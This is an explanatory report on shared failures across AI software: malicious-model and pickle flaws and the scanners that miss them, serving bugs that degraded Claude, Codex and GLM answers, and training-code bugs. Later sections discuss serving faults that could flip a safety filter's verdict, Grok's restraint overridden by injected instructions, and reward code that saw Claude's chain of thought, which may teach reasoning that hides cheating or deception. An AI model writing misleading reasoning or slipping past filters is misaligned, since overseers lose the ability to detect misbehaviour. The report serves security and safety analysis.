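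It also undid a repair in vLLM. In January 2025, vLLM's maintainers disclosed that the engine opened models downloaded from Hugging Face with the restriction off. They fixed this in version 0.7.0 by switching the restriction on, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* (2025) records that in April they warned users that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6. They rated the problem 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An entry in the security company Wiz's database, *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, lists all versions before 0.8.0 as affected.

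vLLM's repair against malicious files consisted of switching on PyTorch's restricted mode, so the repair was certain to fail if the mode failed. An analyst drawing a fault tree in February 2025 might have counted them as two independent safeguards, each with, say, a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives one in ten thousand, but the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred.

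Other software depended on the same version of PyTorch. In 2026, a researcher reported that Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for training and using models, opened one of its saved training files without the restriction. Its developers had instead used a PyTorch feature that adds functions to the allowlist. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1839*, that feature gives no protection before PyTorch 2.6. They fixed their code in a test release of Transformers 5.

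PyTorch disclosed another flaw in the restricted mode on 27 January 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory and might then run code. An allowlist limits which functions a file can call, but it does not help if the code that reads the file mishandles a malformed one. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. PyTorch now tells users that the mode does not stop files from making a program crash or hang, and that memory corruption may still be possible.

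Many people get PyTorch from an intermediary that fixes flaws later than PyTorch's developers do. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a popular version of Linux, as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which fixes the 2025 flaw but not the 2026 one. Everyone who installs PyTorch from the same Debian release has to wait for the same fix.

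There is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. In May 2026, OpenCVE's page *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) showed that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not added that flaw to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. The page also listed a 1.2 percent chance of exploitation, which is low for a flaw with a severity of 9.3. CISA recorded no exploitation of the 2026 flaw either, but that record dates from three days after the disclosure, too early to mean much. Attackers may not need such flaws, because an ordinary malicious pickle file will work as long as popular libraries switch the restriction off.

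### Scanning files before opening them

Where the restriction is off, users depend on scanners, programs that check a pickle file for suspicious instructions without running them. Hugging Face runs one called PickleScan on the files people upload. Qin and colleagues compared PickleScan, two other scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files they had collected.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
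|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes PickleScan's results look better than they were. PickleScan gave no verdict on seven malicious files that an earlier research team had built to evade scanners, and ModelScan and Fickling failed on the same seven. Each scanner has its own method of finding the pickled part inside a larger file, and its developers assumed this method would find everything the machine-learning framework would find. For these files, the frameworks found pickled data that the scanners missed. A company that ran all three scanners would have been no better protected from these files than if it had run one, unless it refused to open any file that a scanner couldn't read.

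Qin and colleagues also built two attacks based on a little-used part of pickle. A file can refer to a function by a number instead of a name, and Python looks the number up in a table that the same file can alter. ModelScan passed both attacks as safe because its checks rely on a file openly naming what it will call. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognize one of the imports. Fickling could not process them because of its own bug.

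Because malicious files are rare, a scanner that flags 28.7 percent of harmless files produces mostly false alarms. If one pickle file in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan would flag all ten malicious files in a set of ten thousand, along with about 2,870 harmless ones, so 99.7 percent of its warnings would be false. The labels on Hugging Face show a similar pattern. Of the 8,859 pickle files for which Qin and colleagues found a scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were Ultralytics YOLO models, which need a function that attackers also use. Another 685 pickle files had no scan result.

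ModelScan raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, and Kellas and colleagues found the same in their test. ModelScan missed 9 of their 84 malicious models and flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones. ModelTracer, a scanner that watches what a model does while loading, flagged no harmless models but missed 40 malicious ones, mainly because it ignored attacks that only read or write files.

DITTO uses the framework to find the pickled part, which solves the problem of the seven hidden files. It then follows the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and gives a language model a summary of how the file uses each suspicious function. The language model decides whether that use fits the rebuilding of a model. This takes about four seconds per file, against a fifth of a second for the others. The near-perfect score needs some caution because Qin and colleagues tested their own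 tool on their own collection. The choice of language model also matters, since DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when they replaced the default model with the small GPT-4.1-nano. These were demonstrations that did no real harm, such as printing a message, but they used the same method as a real attack.

DITTO also takes its list of trusted functions from PyTorch's restricted mode, the safeguard it is meant to supplement. If somebody built a malicious file by combining functions on that list, the restricted mode would open it and DITTO would probably pass it too. Qin and colleagues know of such attacks in other settings, but know of none that works with PyTorch's list.

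### The same unsafe message code in six projects

A large model runs on many chips, sometimes spread over several machines, so a serving engine's processes have to send each other work. Many engines do this through ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object inside it with pickle. This is reasonable if only the engine's own processes can send messages. But if a stranger can reach the port where the engine listens, and the engine doesn't check who is sending, the stranger can send a message that runs code on the server.

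In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found this flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. They then found nearly identical code in other engines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the resemblance to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and the developers of Modular's Max Server engine had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The copied code relied on the network being private.

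| Software | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | checks that each message comes from a holder of a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | incomplete | open in November 2025 |
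| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | none | open in November 2025 |

When many programs install the same package, a bad release affects them all, but one good release can also repair them all. Copied code has no link to the original, so each project had to find and fix the flaw in its own version. Companies usually check for known flaws by comparing a list of their installed packages with a public catalog. That list would include SGLang but not the file its developers copied from vLLM. Oligo adds that some of these flaws persist without a catalog number, so the comparison can't find them.

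Meta's repair made the mistake public in October 2024, and anyone who understood it could search other engines for the same function. The vLLM and TensorRT-LLM repairs came seven months later, and Modular's came eight months later. Oligo gives the month of each repair but not the day on which it warned each team, so its account doesn't reveal how quickly the teams responded. Copied code links the discovery of flaws as well as the flaws themselves, because a researcher or an attacker who finds one instance has a good idea of where to look next. (It also makes a second engine a weaker backup than it appears.)

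Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws to repair first, because published scores for the same flaw can differ. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. For the TensorRT-LLM flaw, Oligo gives 9.3 and DigiconAsia gives 8.8. A company that treats only scores of 9 and above as urgent might have repaired Llama Stack that week or left it for months, depending on which score it saw.

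The number of servers that strangers could have reached is uncertain. Oligo searched the internet and found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to anyone, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. The number of vulnerable AI servers was probably well below the number of open ports, because ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI and an open port is dangerous only if the program behind it reads messages with pickle. Oligo also lists companies that SGLang's developers name as users, including xAI, LinkedIn, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service. The list is evidence of how widely the code had spread, but strangers could not reach an engine on a properly closed network.

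Oligo published recordings of its own attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no attacks by criminals. The company sells a product that detects such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to mention one. But criminals have attacked AI infrastructure of this kind. Oligo points to ShadowRay, a campaign against Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines, in which attackers used the victims' chips to mine cryptocurrency.

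Oligo blames the copying on the speed of open-source AI development, where projects compete on performance and borrow each other's designs. It also says coding assistants such as ChatGPT repeat common patterns whether or not they are safe. This is plausible, and it would spread a flaw to projects whose developers had never seen the original file, but Oligo gives no count of such cases.

The repairs also differ in how much they rely on trusted machines and safe settings. Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry only data, so a message to their software can no longer contain instructions. NVIDIA's key check blocks outsiders, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the group also gets the key and can then attack any machine that still reads its messages with pickle. vLLM's repair depends on a setting because, according to DigiconAsia, the older engine is still vulnerable and operators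 who choose it bring the flaw back. Oligo also advises operators to make the ports unreachable from outside, which protects even SGLang and Sarathi-Serve from outsiders but not from an attacker already on the network.

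## How do serving bugs worsen a chatbot's answers when the model has not changed?

A bug in the software around a model can make its answers worse even if the weights stay the same and no attacker is involved. Such bugs often cause silent failures, so it can take weeks to confirm that something is wrong.

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it did not investigate until late in the month. It found three overlapping bugs. Anthropic blames the decline on these bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

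### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests, though the postmortem does not explain why. At first the bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

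Anthropic's sticky routing tended to keep a user on the same wrong server, which concentrated the bad answers on fewer people. Suppose a user sends ten messages and 0.8 percent of all requests go to the wrong server. If the system picked a new server for each message, about 7.7 percent of such conversations would include at least one degraded answer, and hardly any would include three. If it kept every conversation on its first server, only 0.8 percent of conversations would be affected, but all ten answers in them would be degraded. The total number of bad answers is the same in both cases. Claude's routing was somewhere in between, since Anthropic describes repeat visits to the same server as likely rather than certain.

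About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller. Programmers send many messages over several weeks, and each new session could be routed to the wrong server. The 30 percent includes people who got one poor answer among hundreds as well as people who got poor answers for an afternoon.

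Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the 16 percent peak on Anthropic's own service. On Vertex AI, it affected fewer than four requests in a million between 27 August and 16 September, though this is an average for the period, not a peak. A Bedrock account would therefore have been a good backup against this bug for a company that bought Claude directly from Anthropic, even though both routes led to the same model. But the company would have had to know when to switch, which was hard because degraded answers looked like any others.

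Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of the company's own service and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. It did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

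A single wrong token can damage the rest of an answer, because the model uses it to calculate every later token. This bug was easy to recognize because English readers could spot a Thai greeting, but the compiler bug that Anthropic triggered at almost the same time gave no such obvious sign.

### How the compiler bug dropped the most probable token

Anthropic's TPU software calculates token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In an example from PyTorch, a 32-bit format holds 1.00390625 exactly, while bf16 drops its last binary digit and leaves 1. The part of a TPU that handles this kind of arithmetic works natively in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler by default converts some operations from 16 to 32 bits to speed programs up.

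Extra precision causes trouble when the compiler converts only some of the operations that have to work together. Suppose a reply so far reads "Ibuprofen can" and four tokens could come next. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next token | Probability in 32 bits | Probability in 16 bits | Chance of being picked if "raise" is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 0.4615 | 0.4609 | 0 |
| increase | 0.4605 | 0.4609 | 0.855 |
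| lower | 0.0600 | 0.0601 | 0.111 |
| reduce | 0.0180 | 0.0179 | 0.033 |

Suppose also that the user has set the temperature to zero, so the engine should pick the most probable token every time. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, which is 0.4615. The next operation keeps only the tokens that reach this value, but it compares the 16-bit numbers. "Raise" has 0.4609 there, so the engine discards the most probable token over a difference of 0.0006. Anthropic says only that operations at different precisions disagreed about which token was most probable, so this example shows one way that could happen and doesn't reconstruct the company's code.

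Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the cause to the compiler setting, which was behaving as designed. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and deployed the new code on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

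But the workaround had also been masking a defect in an operation called approximate top-k. Before sampling, the engine selects a short list of the most probable tokens from the model's whole vocabulary. Sorting the whole vocabulary by probability is slow on chips designed for multiplying matrices. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, calculated that in a typical search a TPU of the time could run only four instructions other than matrix multiplication per score before those instructions slowed the search. They concluded that exact selection could not be efficient on such chips and designed an approximate method.

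Their method divides the candidates into bins, keeps only the best candidate in each bin, and can then sort the few that are left. It makes a mistake when two of the best candidates share a bin, because the weaker of them is thrown out. If the program wants the K best candidates and uses L bins, the expected share that it finds, called the recall, is:

expected recall = ((L − 1) ÷ L)^(K − 1)

Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens and the program has to find the best 40. With 128 tokens to a bin there are 782 bins, and the formula gives an expected success rate of 95.1 percent, or about 38 of the 40. This is a slight underestimate, because when two of the best 40 share a bin the formula counts both as lost, although the better one is kept. The JAX library, which programmers use to run this method on TPUs, aims for 95 percent by default.

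The approximate method keeps only the most probable token in each bin, so it can lose the second most probable token overall but never the first. If "raise" is the most probable token and shares a bin with "increase", the method drops "increase". When Anthropic's engineers found the top token missing, the cause was therefore a bug, not an expected error of the approximation. On TPUs, the compiled program did not always carry out the algorithm, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

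The last column of the table shows what a user might notice. With "raise" gone, the engine picks "increase" about 86 percent of the time, and the answer is as good as before. But the chance that it picks "lower" or "reduce", which would tell someone with high blood pressure the opposite of the truth, rises from 7.8 to 14.5 percent. The damage is worst when one word has nearly all the probability, because losing that word leaves the engine to choose among words that the model had rated as almost impossible.

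The bug was also hard to catch because it came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. The record is less clear for Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), the log Anthropic kept during the investigation, listed some Sonnet 4 requests as affected, but according to the postmortem eight days later, engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug in that model. They reversed the change for Sonnet 4 anyway.

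The December workaround was the only thing that kept the defect in approximate top-k from reaching users. A fault tree drawn in July 2025 would probably have left it out, because the engineers had written it for a different problem. After the precision repair, removing the workaround looked like routine cleanup, and even a reviewer who fully understood the precision problem would have had good reason to approve.

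Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which it found no longer reduced speed as much as it once did, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. It also worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler. The approximate operation is part of a public library, so other companies that used it on TPUs may have had the same bug without knowing. They also have reason to want a fast method because selection is still slow. In one example in *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), the JAX operation took nine times as long as the matrix multiplication on a more recent TPU.

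### Why tests and monitoring missed the bugs

Anthropic's release checks did not catch the bugs in time. Before a change reaches everyone, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers spot-check the results, and the change goes to a small "canary" group.

The benchmarks were too noisy to reliably detect a small drop in quality. If Anthropic had put a thousand questions to Sonnet 4 through its public service in mid-August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. If the bug had spoiled half of those answers, the score would have fallen by 0.4 points. For a model that gets 80 percent right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one set of a thousand questions to the next. Detecting the drop reliably would take two sets of roughly 160,000 questions each. In the worst hour, the score would have fallen by about eight points, which would have been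 easy to detect if the questions went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on its live systems suggests that its regular evaluations did not go through that routing.

Evaluations also missed some of the damage because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a reply in which Claude made a mistake partway through and then corrected it, even though a reader would notice the mistake.

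A canary release is best at catching faults in the new version itself. The load-balancing change of 29 August was an ordinary one that worsened a bug already present for 24 days. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them to the change. A canary release may also miss a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes if the small test group's traffic happens to produce other sizes.

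Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the exchanges people were complaining about. The company has kept these limits and says it will build tools for tracing reported problems without giving up users' privacy. Outside auditors who test model endpoints don't have this problem because they write the prompts themselves.

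The reports were also confusing because three bugs affected different models on different platforms at different rates. Two users with the same subscription could have opposite experiences on the same day. Anthropic writes that the combined effect "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". People tend to expect a shared cause to produce uniform failures, so when failures vary, they may conclude that there is no shared cause.

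Besides fixing the bugs, Anthropic has developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. That test would have caught the Thai greetings, but it would not catch a fault that replaces "raise" with "lower".

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Similar complaints about Claude Code began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces them to three changes, only one of which was a bug.

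| Change | In force | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default before answering | 4 March to 7 April | yes |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | once per idle session, but a bug repeated it on every turn |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | yes |

Claude's coding tool keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that later steps can build on it. The cache that holds the processed conversation discards its contents after a period of inactivity. Anthropic's engineers meant the software to remove old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, since it would have to process the conversation again anyway. Because of a bug, the software went on removing reasoning at every turn until the session ended. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning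 behind that task disappeared. Claude carried on without it, and users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The changed conversations also no longer matched what was in the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

The two intended changes were misjudgments. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long reasoning could make the program look frozen, and its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change. The instruction on length passed several weeks of internal testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3 percent drop. In both cases the software worked as the company intended. A risk estimate based on past bugs would leave out such decisions, yet they reach users at least as uniformly as bugs do, since most people never change a default.

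All three changes were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected, so a company that called the same models directly would have seen no decline. The shared cause in 2025 was beneath the model and affected anyone whose request reached the faulty servers, whereas in 2026 it was in one family of programs built on top of the model and affected the users of those programs.

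Two other changes, an internal experiment on message handling and a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, also happened to hide this bug in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the public version, which addresses this problem directly. The bug also got past human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic's 2025 promise to test live systems continuously was of little use here, because such tests mostly examine the model's answers to fresh questions, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

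### What other operators have reported

OpenAI had a more dramatic failure of this kind on 20 February 2024, when ChatGPT produced strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI (2024) attributes it to an optimization that caused inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, to return wrong results in certain chip configurations. The faults in Claude's TPU software also came from attempts to make something better or faster and depended on the hardware setup. But ChatGPT's answers were so plainly nonsense that OpenAI could identify the problem from them alone.

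Users of Codex, a rival to Claude Code, had complained since a new model launched in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no single large cause. The team did find a bug in constrained sampling, which makes the output fit a required format by ruling out tokens that would break it. The bug pushed the model into unfamiliar sequences of tokens, and some replies switched to another language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also removed some older hardware that did slightly worse on evaluations.

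Much of the remaining trouble with Codex came from how people used it. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model for a summary and starts again from that. Over time, more sessions went through this step, and evaluations confirmed that accuracy falls with each summary. In Anthropic's case, investigating complaints uncovered bugs that explained them, but a wave of similar complaints may also come from many users moving toward longer conversations at the same time.

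Claude's English answers switched to Thai and Codex's to Korean within about two months of each other, but the published causes were different. Anthropic's was a speed optimization on TPUs, and OpenAI's was an error in its own sampling code. Any fault that lets improbable tokens through can produce foreign words, because they are always among the tokens a multilingual model can output.

In 2026, GLM-5 models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave garbled and repetitive answers that its engineers couldn't reproduce in ordinary tests. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's own account, they reproduced the problem by imitating live conditions and increasing the load. Zhipu uses separate machines to read the prompt and to write the reply, and the reading machines send their intermediate calculations into the writing machines' memory. When a request ended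 early, the writing machine could reuse that memory while data from the old request was still arriving. Zhipu fixed this by making the writing machine wait for confirmation that all transfers had finished. A bug like this links failures through traffic, since users online at the busiest time are the most likely to get bad answers.

Zhipu also found a way to detect the problem as it happens. Many engines speed up writing by having a fast method guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects. When text was garbled, the main model accepted very few guesses, and when it was repetitive, the model accepted unusually many. Zhipu's software now stops a reply when the acceptance rate is too low or too high. Nobody has to read the conversation, so this avoids the privacy problem that Anthropic had. The method detects only faults that disturb the acceptance rate, so it would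 probably miss the single swapped word in the ibuprofen example.

In August 2026, xAI's Grok began giving some users incoherent answers. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and that the problem is over. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) traces the word "glitch" to a reply from the Grok account and warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. xAI's engineers have not publicly explained the cause, so the episode can't be classified as a serving fault.

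### Could a serving bug weaken a safety filter?

None of these operators reports that a fault in an engine, compiler or cache made a safety filter miss harmful text. The nearest public case is from July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added outdated instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about causing offense. The update was live for 16 hours. Because the instructions applied to Grok's replies across X, they weakened its restraint in many conversations at once.

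That fault was in the code that prepares the model's instructions, and it overrode the model's caution without changing any filter. The explanation also comes only from xAI, and Elon Musk had announced a significant update to Grok just days earlier, so outsiders cannot rule out that a change in the model contributed.

A dropped token could in principle affect a filter more than a chatbot. In the ibuprofen example, a synonym usually replaced the lost word. Some filters, however, are language models that give their verdict as a single word, either "acceptable" or "harmful". Neither word has a synonym among the possible verdicts, so losing the more probable token reverses the verdict every time.

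Operators would probably notice a fault that reverses verdicts at random, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose a filter handles a million requests a day, a thousand of them harmful, and normally judges them all correctly. If a bug reverses one verdict in a hundred, the filter lets ten harmful requests through but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Blocked requests rise from 1,000 to 10,980, and users complain. A fault that only tips doubtful cases toward "acceptable" would be much harder to find, because blocks would become slightly rarer and the people whose harmful requests got through would have no reason to report it.

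## Can a bug in shared training code affect many models at once?

Yes, and its effects can last longer than those of a serving bug. When Anthropic's engineers reversed their faulty changes in September 2025, Claude's answers recovered because the weights had not changed. A bug in training software changes the weights, and correcting the software doesn't change them back. Every model trained with the faulty version, and every copy of that model, keeps the effect until developers retrain it.

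### Why training bugs are hard to notice

During training, a program has a language model predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The program then calculates the loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse, and the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. It changes all the weights slightly and moves on to the next texts.

Training tends to hide errors in the code that runs it. If the program slightly miscalculates the loss, it still reduces the miscalculated value, and the model still learns to write. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2021 that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse" (quoted in the blog post *the quest for prng*).

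Developers also have little to compare a newly trained model with. An engineer can check a serving engine for faults by running the same weights on an engine that works correctly and seeing whether the answers are better. With a new model, nobody knows beforehand how well it should do, and two correct training runs that start from different random numbers produce somewhat different models. Training a large model a second time just to check the code would usually cost too much.

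### An average of averages

A well-documented case concerns gradient accumulation, a way of training with less memory. Developers often want to base each weight update on a large batch of texts, but the batch may not fit in the chip's memory. The program can instead process several small batches in turn, add up their gradients, and then update the weights once. The result should be the same as with one large batch.

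In October 2024, Benjamin Marie noticed that the loss was higher with gradient accumulation than without it. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, a company that makes software for adapting models, traces the difference to how training programs averaged the loss. According to Unsloth, another developer had found the problem in 2021, but it was still there three years later.

The program should average the loss over all the tokens that the model had to predict. Suppose two small batches have total losses L₁ and L₂ and contain m₁ and m₂ tokens:

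correct loss = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

faulty loss = ½ × (L₁ ÷ m₁ + L₂ ÷ m₂)

The faulty version averages each batch separately and then averages the two averages. This gives a short batch as much influence as a long one, as these invented figures show.

| Batch | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token | Correct weight of each token | Faulty weight of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 30 | 3 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
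| Long | 90 | 90 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

The correct loss is 120 ÷ 100, or 1.2, and the faulty loss is 2. Each token in the short batch counts five times as much as it should, and each token in the long batch a little over half as much. Real gaps are often smaller. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user on PyTorch's forum worked through the same error for texts of 7 and 10 tokens, where each token in the shorter text counts about 21 percent too much and each token in the longer text about 15 percent too little.

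Unsloth writes that the bug harms everyone's training runs, but the two formulas in its derivation agree when the batches contain equal numbers of tokens. Developers who cut their training text into equal pieces therefore avoided this error. Unsloth's proof that accumulation raises the loss also assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length, which makes the tokens of short texts harder to predict. If the short batch in the table had a loss of 1 per token and the long batch 3 per token, the faulty loss would be 2 and the correct loss 2.8, so the bug would lower the loss.

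Researchers found that rounding, which many people had blamed for the discrepancy, was not the main cause, because the gap remained when they accumulated with more precise numbers. Unsloth then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, on sixteen texts per update, divided into small batches in different ways. It compared each result with the one from processing all sixteen texts together, using a single number that combines the differences in all the weights. That number grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the texts were split into more batches, while rounding accounted for only 0.0068. These results show that the bug changed the models, but Unsloth did not test whether the adapters did worse at any task.

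### Affected libraries and their repairs

The affected software included the Trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs the training loop for people who don't want to write their own. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that each model in the library came with a default loss function that averaged over each batch it received. The Trainer used these functions because they were simple to use, and so did many other training programs, so the same default reached people working on unrelated models. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of the Transformers team, credits Unsloth with finding that "most training frameworks" had critical problems of this kind, but does not list the frameworks. Nobody has published a count of the models involved.

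Hugging Face changed the code within a day of Unsloth's report. The new code adds up the loss across all the small batches and divides it by the total number of tokens. The company began with the most popular models and planned to ask volunteers to help with the rest. The Transformers developer tested the repair on a small model by comparing accumulated pairs of four-text batches with single batches of eight. The two loss curves differed slightly before the repair and agreed to about five decimal places afterwards.

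Training on several chips also causes the same error. Each chip processes its own share of the texts and has only its own token count. To get the exact average, the chips have to exchange counts before every update, which takes time. The developer found that results without the exchange were much closer to correct than before the repair, and let users choose whether to turn it on. Two teams using the same corrected library can therefore still train with slightly different formulas.

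People who write their own loss functions did not get the repair automatically. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells them to use the token count that the Trainer supplies, because otherwise the Trainer divides by the number of steps. That count was wrong in some cases until Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected it in May 2026. A language model never has to predict the first token of a text, since nothing comes before it, but the old code apparently counted that token anyway. This makes the loss a tenth too low for a text of ten tokens and a tenth of a percent too low for a text of a thousand. The mistake was milder than the one in 2024 because it gave all the tokens in an update the same influence.

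### Repeated random numbers

In 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa described on Reddit a fault caused by combining two pieces of software that each worked correctly. Developers often alter training examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping an image, so that a model doesn't memorize them. Many generated the random numbers with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, while PyTorch loaded the data through several worker processes at once.

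According to PyCoder's Weekly, a newsletter for Python programmers, PyTorch created each worker as a copy of the main program, including the current state of NumPy's random-number generator. A generator always produces the same sequence from the same state, so all the workers drew identical numbers. Programmers who knew about the problem could prevent it by giving each worker its own starting point, which takes about two lines of code.

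The workers could also draw the same numbers again on each pass through the data, as a user points out in the PyTorch forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* Suppose four workers share 10,000 images, each image needs one random number, and training lasts fifty passes. The developer expects 500,000 different numbers. If the main program never uses the generator, the workers produce only 2,500 and use each one 200 times. The loss still falls normally, but the model sees less variety than its developer intended.

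Pärnamaa analyzed thousands of public code repositories that used PyTorch with their own datasets and, according to *the quest for prng*, concluded that the vast majority had the problem. The mistake was therefore common in public code, but his analysis doesn't show how many models it affected. Many public repositories hold coursework or abandoned experiments, and large developers keep their training code private. How much the repetition hurt a model would also depend on how much its training relied on random changes.

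Programmers disagreed about whether to call this a bug. One participant in the forum thread had reported it to the PyTorch project and came away thinking it was a well-documented "gotcha". *the quest for prng* argues that it is a feature. The label makes little difference to someone who did not know about the behavior, but it affects how long the behavior lasts, because maintainers have less reason to change something they regard as correct. Hugging Face similarly described its old way of averaging as mostly a default that users should have updated themselves. A risk estimate based only on what maintainers classify as bugs would miss both cases.

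### Reward code that could see a model's reasoning

Training faults can also weaken the evidence that a model is safe. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, reward code scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. If the reward code has access to the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what led to the answer.

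In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the following April, reports that a technical error had broken this rule for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later reported it in 7.8 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

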